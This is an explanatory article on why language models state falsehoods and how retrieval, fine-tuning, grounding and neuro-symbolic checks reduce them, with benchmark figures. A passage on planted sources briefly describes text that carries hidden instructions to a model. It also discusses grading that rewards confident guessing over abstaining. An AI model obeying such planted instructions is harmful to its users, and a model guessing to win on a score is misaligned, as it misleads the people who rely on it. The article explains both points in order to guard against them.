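# Retrieval, preference-based fine-tuning, embodied grounding and neuro-symbolic reasoning as routes to factual reliability in AI

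## Factual reliability and the causes of false statements

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do many search assistants and programming tools. The models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Hallucinations can cause concrete harm. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 because their legal research cited court cases that did not exist.

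Developers have four main remedies for false statements. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds relevant documents to the model's input before it answers. Preference-based fine-tuning trains the model towards answers that people prefer. Embodied grounding ties the model's words to perception and the results of action, for instance through a robot or a simulator. Neuro-symbolic systems pair a neural network with explicit rules, programs or logic that can check its inferences. How much each of these can help depends on why the model states something false.

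### How a language model learns

Training begins with pretraining, for which developers collect a large body of text and use software to cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of its probability on "Paris". Whenever the model gives the real next token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable next time. To write, the program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The pretrained network is called a base model, and the information it can produce from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge.

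This procedure does not mark sentences as true or false. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model is given only examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so errors of that kind disappear as models grow. Arbitrary facts follow no pattern, and the article compares learning them to labelling photographs of pets with each animal's birthday, which no algorithm, however advanced, can work out from the picture.

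Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example dialogues and usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers often use this stage partly to reduce hallucination.

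### Factuality, groundedness, calibration and abstention

A statement is grounded if its source supports it, and factual if it agrees with the world. Suppose a museum leaflet misprints the year the Eiffel Tower opened as 1899, and a visitor asks a model to summarise the leaflet. If the model writes that the tower opened in 1899, its statement is grounded but false, because the tower opened in 1889. If it writes 1889 instead, the statement is factual but, as a summary of that leaflet, ungrounded.

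Studies of hallucination often measure only one of these properties, so a reader has to check which one a figure refers to. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* uses the common division of hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which contradict the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text. A faithfulness hallucination may contradict the supplied text or add something that the text neither confirms nor refutes.

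Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts do not help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

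Abstention means declining to answer or admitting that one does not know. A calibrated model could avoid many false statements by abstaining whenever its confidence is low. Much of the theory of hallucination concerns the obstacles to this policy.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang give the most developed account of why language models make false statements, first in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and then in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*. They argue that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Researchers can therefore apply what they already know about why classifiers make mistakes to text generation.

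The argument starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains valid examples only. The model's error rate is the total probability with which it generates members of E. Now set the model an examination called "Is it valid?". Half of the examination consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors drawn uniformly at random. The model sits the examination through a simple rule: if it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

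error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of two comes from the weights in the examination. Each false text has a weight of 1/(2|E|), so wrongly accepting one adds that much to the misclassification rate. But the rule accepts a text only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that weight. The other mistake is to reject a valid text because the model gives it too low a probability. Valid texts make up half of the examination, so the rejected ones have twice as much weight in the training text as in the examination. A calibrated model gives its low-rated texts, taken together, about the same total probability as they have in the training text. The valid texts among them can account for only a little of that total, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must belong to errors.

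The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday has 364 wrong dates against one right date and one valid admission of ignorance, so the ratio is about 0.5%. The second correction, δ, measures miscalibration in a narrow sense, as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to its high-rated texts and the probability of those same texts in the training distribution. If a model misclassifies 10% of the examination and δ is one percentage point, its error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 1, or about 18%.

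δ should be small after pretraining because pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. If δ were not zero, scaling the high-rated probabilities up or down would lower the cross-entropy, so training would not yet have reached its minimum. Consistent with this, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

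The misclassification rate can be calculated for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays that never appeared in the training text. Training carries no information about those dates, so on these facts the classifier can only guess and is wrong half the time. Because the error rate is at least twice the misclassification rate, it is at least the probability that the text calls for a fact the model never saw.

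Nobody can observe that probability directly, but there is an old way to estimate it, which goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen just once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates the share that the training text missed. Kalai and Vempala had already derived a bound of this kind, for models that receive no prompt and never abstain. The later work covers prompts and abstentions, and shows that with a probability of at least 99%

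error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are answers to a question appearing only once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question.

For a billion training examples about birthdays, of which 20% appear once, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55%, and the third is about 159 divided by 31,623, or 0.50%. Subtracting both from 20% means that a perfectly calibrated model must err on at least 18.9% of its output. With a million examples, the third term rises to nearly 12% and the minimum error rate falls below 8%, so the formula is informative mainly at the scale at which developers train large models. At that scale, it is also close to the best possible bound. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer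 in its training data. For people not in that data, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. With the same billion examples, its error rate is at most about 20%.

The theory assumes error-free training data. Real collections contain falsehoods, which would raise the rate, so the lower bound still holds. Kalai and colleagues add that a follow-up experiment by other researchers largely confirmed the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. The bound does not explain some familiar errors. Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear many times, on authors' web pages and in catalogues. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning networks that represent the matter badly. Their example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3, which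 reads the name in chunks of several letters, over ten trials answered two or three, whereas DeepSeek-R1 spelled the name out letter by letter and found one.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle remove all of these errors from a base model, as Vempala (2025) acknowledges in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the same work. This leaves open why finished assistants still invent dates.

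Kalai and colleagues point to the tests developers use to choose among models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that does not know a birthday and guesses "10 September" has one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave a little.

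OpenAI's results show how misleading accuracy can be as a measure of reliability. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the company's o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many false statements.

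The *Nature* version adds an experiment on how this affects a remedy. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14% of all questions. Accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, because some of the discarded answers had been right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

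The argument shows that guessing is the best policy under such grading, but not how much of a given product's hallucination comes from grading and how much from the model's inability to judge its own uncertainty. Adding a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when the search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a better expected score than not answering. Benchmarks can reverse the incentive by penalizing wrong answers.

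### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Several papers claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects the main arguments.

One proof that every model must hallucinate uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinities are larger than others. The proof starts with a list of all possible models and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on, so that every model is wrong at least once. The logic is sound, but the correct answers are defined to make the models fail, and nobody has shown that facts about birthdays or drug doses behave like that. The proof also counts every output other than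 the designated answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

A second argument rests on the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong on infinitely many programs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a table could store the correct answers for those programs, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem. The proof depends on requiring the model to answer.

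They also argue that some bodies of fact will not fit into any model of a given size, because such a model has a finite description and there are far more possible bodies of fact than descriptions of that length. This argument assumes that the model has to reproduce an unlimited stock of arbitrary facts from its weights.

A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that answers whatever its question-and-answer database and calculator cover, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Their lower bound does not rule out such a system, because the bound applies to calibrated models and a model that never errs must have a large δ, which measures departure from the training distribution. People state birthdays in ordinary text, so a model that declines to give every birthday it has not seen departs from that distribution. Kalai and Vempala likewise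 warn that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, although their paper's title may suggest that it does.

This reply itself assumes that the system can detect gaps in its own knowledge. That is easy for a database, where an entry is either present or missing, but harder for a neural network, and more knowledge does not always help. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, which a small model with no Māori can simply decline to answer, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

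Abstaining to avoid errors also means leaving some answerable questions unanswered, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows for formal questions. In a consistent mathematical theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some sentences are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. Suppose a computable system always returned an output, answering "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and was free to abstain on the rest. The sentences that received a "yes" would then form a computable set separating the provable from the refutable. Logicians proved long ago that no such set exists, so a computable system that always returns an output and is never wrong must abstain on some sentences that are provable or refutable.

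The result holds for neural, symbolic and hybrid systems, so adding a proof checker does not avoid it. However, it is a worst-case result and does not measure how often a deployed model errs. It also does not apply to every domain. For arithmetic with addition only, an algorithm exists that answers every question correctly. The impossibility proofs rule out a machine that answers every question and is always right, but not one that is seldom wrong about the questions it does answer. For most purposes, the useful question is how many questions a machine can answer at that standard.

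### Counting errors

There is a trade-off between coverage and error, so a single percentage can be misleading. Three measures recur in the literature. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and answers 45 correctly, 5 partly correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 30.

The hallucination rate on missed questions is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly:

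wrong ÷ (partly correct + wrong + declined) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 36%.

The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and leaves abstentions at zero:

100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ (all questions) = 45 − 20 = 25.

To find the claim-level hallucination rate, checkers assess every claim in each answer. Suppose each of the 70 answers is a short paragraph containing four checkable claims, 280 in total. Checkers judge 42 of them false or unsupported. These are the 20 wrong main answers and 22 supporting details, some of which appear in paragraphs whose main answer was right. The rate is 42 ÷ 280, or 15%.

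One model thus has a hallucination rate of 36% or 15%, depending on the definition. If the same model guessed on the 30 questions it had declined and got 3 right, its accuracy would rise from 45% to 48%. But it would then have 47 wrong answers, so its net score would fall from 25 to 1, and its hallucination rate on missed questions would rise to 47 ÷ 52, or 90%. This rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, and only 47% of all its answers would be wrong.

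The formulas for missed questions and the net score follow *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Jackson and colleagues concede a weakness in the net score, which is that a model that declined every question would score zero and so would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. They told the models that abstaining was better than a wrong answer, yet every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%.

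### Where errors enter

Gustave Eiffel was born in December 1832 and his tower opened in the spring of 1889, so he was 56 at the opening. A model asked for his age at the opening can make a mistake at four points.

The model may have missing knowledge because neither its weights nor its input contain Eiffel's date of birth. A source with the wrong date, like the misprinted leaflet, has the same effect because it doesn't supply the true one. The model can still avoid a false statement by declining to answer. If it produces a plausible date instead, the error is guessing.

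Misuse of evidence occurs when the right document is in the input but the model misinterprets it. For example, a page may give 1887 as the start of construction and 1889 as the opening, and the model answers 1887 when asked for the opening year. Kalai and Vempala observe that such errors are not statistically inevitable, since a checker that compares the answer with the source can filter them out.

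Faulty inference is left over when every fact is correct. The model subtracts 1832 from 1889, gets 57 and overlooks the December birthday.

Retrieval addresses missing knowledge by adding relevant text to the model's input, such as a page with Eiffel's dates. The model can then misuse that text, which developers try to catch by checking an answer's citations against the documents.

Preference-based fine-tuning mainly addresses guessing, because it can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know" than to give an invented date. This works only if the people or programs scoring the answers rate "I don't know" higher.

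Embodied grounding addresses another kind of missing knowledge, the current state of the physical surroundings, which no collection of text records. A camera can show whether a cup is on the table, and a failed grasp can reveal a bad plan, but neither provides historical facts such as Eiffel's date of birth.

Neuro-symbolic systems address faulty inference. The model translates the problem into a program or a logical formula, a step called formalisation, and a sound formal system then derives only what follows from the premises. If the model mistranslates the question or supplies a false premise, such as 1887 as the opening year, the formal system will correctly derive an answer from the wrong input.

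## How retrieval-augmented generation supplies evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies missing knowledge by adding retrieved passages to the model's input, where the model can use them just as it uses the user's words.

A question from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) asks who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American television series. The answer, Tommy Morgan, is in Wikipedia, but few people write about it, so a model may well not have learned it.

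### From a question to a cited answer

Software cuts the documents into passages before anyone asks a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name. Such short passages let the system retrieve the sentences about the theme song without the rest of Morgan's career. But a cut can also separate information needed to answer a question. If one passage contains Morgan's name and the next begins "He played harmonica on the theme", neither answers the question alone.

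The system then searches the passages, usually in two ways. Keyword search ranks them by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, so "Rockford" counts for far more than "song". It works well for names, but it would miss a passage that uses "mouth organ" and "title music" in place of the question's words.

Vector search can find that passage. A neural network called an encoder converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts on the same subject get similar vectors. Another encoder converts the question. The system multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and a higher sum means a better match. The encoders learn from questions paired with passages that contain the answer, which is how "harmonica" and "mouth organ" can get similar vectors. Comparing the question with all 21 million vectors would be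 slow, so the index uses an approximate search that finds most of the best matches.

Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge the two rankings, gives a passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) in each list and adds the two scores. A passage ranked third by keywords and first by vectors scores 1/63 + 1/61, or 0.032. It beats a passage ranked first by keywords but fortieth by vectors, which scores 0.026.

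A reranker may then reorder the best few dozen passages. The encoder compressed each passage before the question was known, but a reranker processes the question and passage together, so it can push down a passage about the harmonica part in some other theme song. Reranking is too slow for millions of passages but fast enough for fifty. In *The search relevance factory*, the search consultant Turnbull (2026) mentions combinations of these steps so elaborate that a single query runs to several pages. Not every system needs all these steps. Lewis and colleagues used vector search without a reranker and still did better on three of four question sets than an earlier system that had one.

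Finally, a program places the top passages in the model's input next to the question, each with a label such as a number or a web address. Developers usually instruct the model to answer from the passages and give the label of the one it relied on. The model writes "Tommy Morgan" and the label, and the interface turns the label into a link. The model generates the label the same way as the rest of the answer, so the label can also be wrong.

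### The probability of a right answer

Lewis and colleagues expressed the process as a formula:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document)

The sum covers the few documents that the retriever ranks highest, five or ten during training. Each "document" is a 100-word passage. P(document | question) is the weight the retriever gives the passage, and P(answer | question, document) is the probability that the language model produces the answer with that passage in its input.

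Suppose the retriever returns two passages. One comes from Morgan's biography, has a weight of 0.7, and gives the model a 0.9 chance of answering correctly. The other is about the television series and does not name the harmonica player. It has a weight of 0.3, and with it the model has only a 0.2 chance, mostly from memory. The total is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

If the retriever swapped the weights, the total would fall to 0.41, even though the language model was unchanged. If the retriever put all its weight on the biography, the total would rise only to 0.9, because the model still gets the answer wrong from that passage one time in ten. The 0.2 chance of answering correctly without the right passage is plausible. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues' system was correct 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved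 passages contained the answer.

The retriever computes the weights from the vector scores by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A lead of 0.85 over the other passage gives a split of 70 to 30.

Lewis and colleagues trained the system only to make the correct answer more probable, without telling it which passage was the right one. This also improves the retriever, because training raises the weight of any passage whose share of the correct answer's probability is larger than its current weight. In the example, the biography supplies 0.63 of the 0.69 probability, or 91%, but has a weight of only 70%, so training raises its weight. They updated only the question encoder and the language model, and kept the passage vectors fixed because recomputing them throughout training requires a lot of processing.

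In a variant of the formula, each token of the answer can draw on a different passage. This helped when the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, because one passage mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and another mentioned *A Farewell to Arms*.

Most current assistants don't compute the sum explicitly. They receive all the passages in one input, and how much each passage counts is determined inside the network. The formula still explains how such a system can fail, but nobody can read the passages' weights directly from the system.

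### Searching more than once

Some questions need more than one search. Another FACTS question asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers: the Briton who defeated Vazik Kazarian at the 1960 Olympics, a Moroccan who competed in the light welterweight event there, and a Dane who competed in both 1960 and 1964. The question doesn't name the boxers, so a search for its wording is unlikely to find their birth years. Answering it requires identifying the boxers, looking up each one, and adding the years, which come to 5,821.

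In agentic search, the model writes its own search queries. A program runs each query and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then either answers or uses them to write another query. An early example was OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and quote from the pages it opened. It repeated fewer common misconceptions than GPT-3 alone and seems to have invented fewer facts. OpenAI attributed the drop in misconceptions to the search engine's filtering and to instructions to prefer reliable sources.

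Retrievers now mostly receive queries written by models, which differ from those people type. *Q2D-Web* (Bykov, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 70,000 model-written queries in ten languages, derived from real users' questions, over a collection of 190 million web documents. The ranking of the retrievers changed substantially with the subject, language and type of query, so a developer cannot simply pick the one with the best overall score.

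The loop can make up for a bad first search, but the result also depends on whether the model searches for the right thing and stops at the right time. Developers can train a model to do both better.

### How much browsing reduces errors

The cleanest comparison tests the same language model with and without retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues did this with BART, a small model with 400 million parameters. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by BART alone and the other by BART with retrieval. They judged the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the clue written by BART alone more factual in 7.1%. The system with retrieval also outperformed a much larger model on Natural Questions, scoring 44.5% against 34.5% for T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters and answered without retrieval.

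OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes a similar comparison for newer models. OpenAI asked for long answers to three sets of prompts. Two sets came from the LongFact benchmark, one on broad concepts and one on specific objects such as people and places. The third came from the FActScore benchmark and asked for biographies. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table gives the claim-level hallucination rate without and with browsing.

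| Model | Concepts | Specific objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it cut the error rate by almost 75% for gpt-5-thinking and by more than 85% for o4-mini. It helped little with concepts, and o4-mini made slightly more errors there when browsing. This is probably because many texts explain a broad concept, while the dates and jobs in a person's life may appear on only a few pages.

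Even with browsing, o3 made more errors on every set than gpt-5-thinking did without it. Something in the newer model's training had reduced its errors by more than browsing reduced o3's.

These rates count only what a model asserts, so a model can lower its rate by leaving out doubtful details. The prompts also seem easier than those in ordinary use. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, again with browsing, a different automated grader found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so gpt-5-thinking did not achieve its lower rate by saying much less. Human checkers agreed with that grader on only 75% of claims, so error rates this small are uncertain.

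### The four parts of FACTS

FACTS, a benchmark Google released in December 2025, tests several ways a model can get its facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts, whose scores are averaged to give the overall score. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private.

The Parametric part has 2,104 short questions that the model must answer from memory. The *Rockford Files* question is one of them. Every answer is in Wikipedia, but Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models all failed to answer without search.

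In the Search part, every model can use the same web search tool to answer 1,884 questions. Many of the questions need several steps, like the one about the boxers. The models averaged between three and five searches per question.

The Grounding part measures groundedness by giving the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and requiring a long answer based only on that document. Two other models judge the answer, which counts as wrong if it contains even one unsupported claim. An evasive answer, such as a summary of a financial report that mentions only "challenges", also counts as wrong.

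The Multimodal part contains questions about images, such as which genus a photographed butterfly belongs to. The answer must include the essential facts and must not contradict the image or a list of facts that people compiled.

These are some of the December 2025 results, in per cent:

| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
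| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 |

The difference between GPT-5 mini's scores of 16.0% and 67.9% does not isolate the effect of search, because the two parts use different questions, chosen in different ways. Cheng and colleagues do give one comparison on the same questions. On a subset of the Search part, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it, a modest gain, though from older models.

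The Search part excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search, so the model had scored zero on the questions that remained. With search, it scored 60.0% on them. This gain somewhat overstates the effect of search, because a model that tries again without search would get a few right by luck, but most of it must still come from the documents.

Search also narrows the gap between models, because a small model that has memorised little can still find and read a page. Among the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, Parametric scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4%, while Search scores ranged only from 60.0% to 83.8%.

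Even with a search engine, Gemini 3 Pro usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining when it didn't have the right one. It declined 4.4% of the Search questions and answered about 11.8% wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate on missed questions about 73%.

By 25 March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Search part with 85.56% and the Parametric part with 78.93%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.17%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal with 46.86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had the best average, 67.71%, but this was below the 68.8% that Gemini 3 Pro had scored in December. If Kaggle still weighted the four parts equally, the newer model averaged about 53% on Grounding and Multimodal, compared with almost 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. Although it had become better at finding facts,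 it apparently had not improved at keeping to a document or an image.

### Why search exhausts short-answer tests

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI's models often guessed, tests a model's memory. OpenAI ran it without web access, and gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly. Google DeepMind uses a cleaned-up version, SimpleQA Verified, to measure the knowledge stored in a model's weights (parametric knowledge). It reports scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

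Search removes much of the difficulty, because each question has one short answer that does not change and the model only has to find one page and copy a name or a date from it. The Parametric part of FACTS, which has the same kind of question, shows how large the difference can be. Cheng and colleagues got provisional answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, and people then confirmed or corrected them. The model had therefore found nearly all the answers that people left unchanged when it could search, but it scored 63.2% from memory. The selection of questions favours search, since the test excludes questions without a supported answer, but any test made of easily found facts has a similar bias.

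Once nearly every model can find the page that contains the answer, the remaining errors may reflect ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key as much as differences between models. Newer tests therefore need questions that models cannot answer with a single search. For one subset of FACTS Search, question writers had to make sure that the answer did not appear on the first page of search results.

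### What training cannot supply

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its developers collected the training text. Retraining moves this cutoff later but doesn't remove it. With retrieval, a developer can add a page to the index on the day it appears, and Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index updates the system's answers without retraining. FACTS does not measure this advantage, because Cheng and colleagues excluded Search questions whose answers were likely to change within five years.

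Newer models still struggle with rare facts, the kind from which Kalai and colleagues derived their minimum error rate. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed for the AA-Omniscience benchmark in spring 2026, at 57%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon later that year had the best net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with 54 out of 100 on a revised version of the benchmark. A retrieval system needs only one page that contains the fact, as long as the search finds it.

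Retrieval also gives the reader a source to check. A model without search can produce references too, but it has to recall them from its weights. The researcher Akari Asai found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong when reviewing scientific literature, according to a report on Human Progress. GPT-4o made about twice as many such errors. When a system has retrieved a page, the reader can open it and see whether it supports the answer. The page may still be wrong, and *WebGPT*, which almost always attempted an answer, sometimes quoted unreliable pages.

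## How retrieval fails

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that gpt-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of the questions contain errors, so that test leaves almost no room for improvement. Their own benchmark, HalluHard, asks for long answers with citations on specialist subjects. Even the best system with search had a hallucination rate of 30% on it.

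A retrieval system may miss the evidence or return only part of it, and the source itself may be wrong. Even when given a good source, the model may answer from its weights instead, or cite the source for a claim that isn't in it.

### The search misses the evidence

Sometimes the right passage is in the index but ranks too low to reach the model, and reranking addresses this. Suppose the first search puts the right passage among its top fifty results for 90% of questions, and in 95% of those cases the reranker moves it into the top five, which go to the model. The model then receives the right passage for 85.5% of questions (0.9 × 0.95). Even a perfect reranker could not raise this above 90%, because it can only reorder what the first search returned.

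Retrieval fails more often when a question needs several facts, because every search must succeed. If the search for each of the three Olympic boxers' birth years independently succeeds 90% of the time, the system finds all three for only 73% of such questions.

Better ranking doesn't help if the system cannot open the document. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and Fan and colleagues note that the models they tested could not open PDFs directly from search result links. A model may then have only a paper's title and a few lines of its text, without the page that contains the relevant detail.

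Corrective retrieval, or CRAG, is meant to correct searches that return the wrong passages. A small additional model grades how relevant each passage is to the question. If at least one passage gets a high grade, the system keeps only the useful sentences. If all the grades are low, it discards the passages and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the passages with web results.

Unlike a reranker, corrective retrieval can reach documents outside the original index. But its grader can reject a good passage or accept a useless one, and the web may not contain the answer either. Searching the open web also removes the protection of an index limited to vetted documents.

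### The evidence is incomplete

A passage can be relevant without answering the question, like the one about *The Rockford Files* that does not name the harmonica player. A relevance grader could reasonably rate it highly, but the model would still have to guess the answer.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) has a model judge whether the documents contain enough to infer the answer. Another automated check labels each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, counting every wrong answer as a hallucination. Together, the two labels help a developer find the fault. If the answer was wrong even though the documents were sufficient, the model misused the evidence or reasoned badly, and a better search engine would not have helped. If the documents were insufficient, the search did not find enough evidence and the model guessed when it should have abstained.

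Declining to answer whenever the documents are insufficient prevents false answers but also discards some correct ones. Lewis and colleagues' system was correct about 12% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. If a model faces 30 questions with insufficient documents and answers 6 correctly and 18 wrongly and declines the rest, a strict rule would remove 18 false statements and 6 true ones. That is probably worthwhile in medicine but may not be in a pub quiz.

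Under a less strict rule, the model declines to answer only when the documents are insufficient and its confidence is low. This keeps some of the correct answers that come from memory. The rule is only as reliable as the model's calibration, which got worse in GPT-4 during reinforcement learning.

### The source is wrong, outdated or planted

Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of outdated documents with two copies of Wikipedia, from December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between those dates. It named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with the 2018 copy, but only 4% with the 2016 copy. The old pages were relevant and sufficient, and had been correct when written.

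Updating the index solves this only if the search also ranks the newer page above the older one. Developers can attach dates to passages and favor recent ones, but a page's date may change when someone corrects a typo, even if nobody has rechecked the facts.

Some falsehoods are planted deliberately, since anyone who can publish a web page or edit a shared document can try to get false text into a system's input. The text has to rank well for the expected question, and its author can improve its ranking by using words people are likely to search for. Planted text can also contain instructions to the model. The model receives documents and the user's request in the same input, so it may follow these instructions when it should treat them as quoted material.

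The main defence is to control which sources the system may use. For example, Fan and colleagues instruct the program that checks legal citations for HalluHard to prefer official court websites and legal codes, and to use other reputable databases for secondary confirmation. A system can also compare several sources, but only independent ones add evidence. If ten travel sites copy the year from the misprinted Eiffel Tower leaflet, the search returns ten passages that agree on 1899 because they all repeat the same error.

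Restricting the index to official sources doesn't remove every false page, because official sources contain mistakes too, and it leaves the system able to answer fewer questions. A reranker does little to filter out false pages, because a false page can be as relevant as a true one. Checking whether the source supports the answer doesn't help either, because a false page supports the false answer drawn from it.

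### The model answers from its weights

Sometimes a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In the test with political leaders, the system mostly followed the documents, as its 4% score with the old index shows. But that system used a small language model trained to rely on retrieved passages. A much larger model has more stored knowledge that can override a passage.

To study such knowledge conflicts, researchers typically ask a model a question without documents, ask it again with a passage in which the relevant fact has been changed, and compare the answers. Suppose a model first answers 1889 when asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and is then given a passage that says 1899. It has followed the passage if it switches to 1899 and answered from its weights if it repeats 1889.

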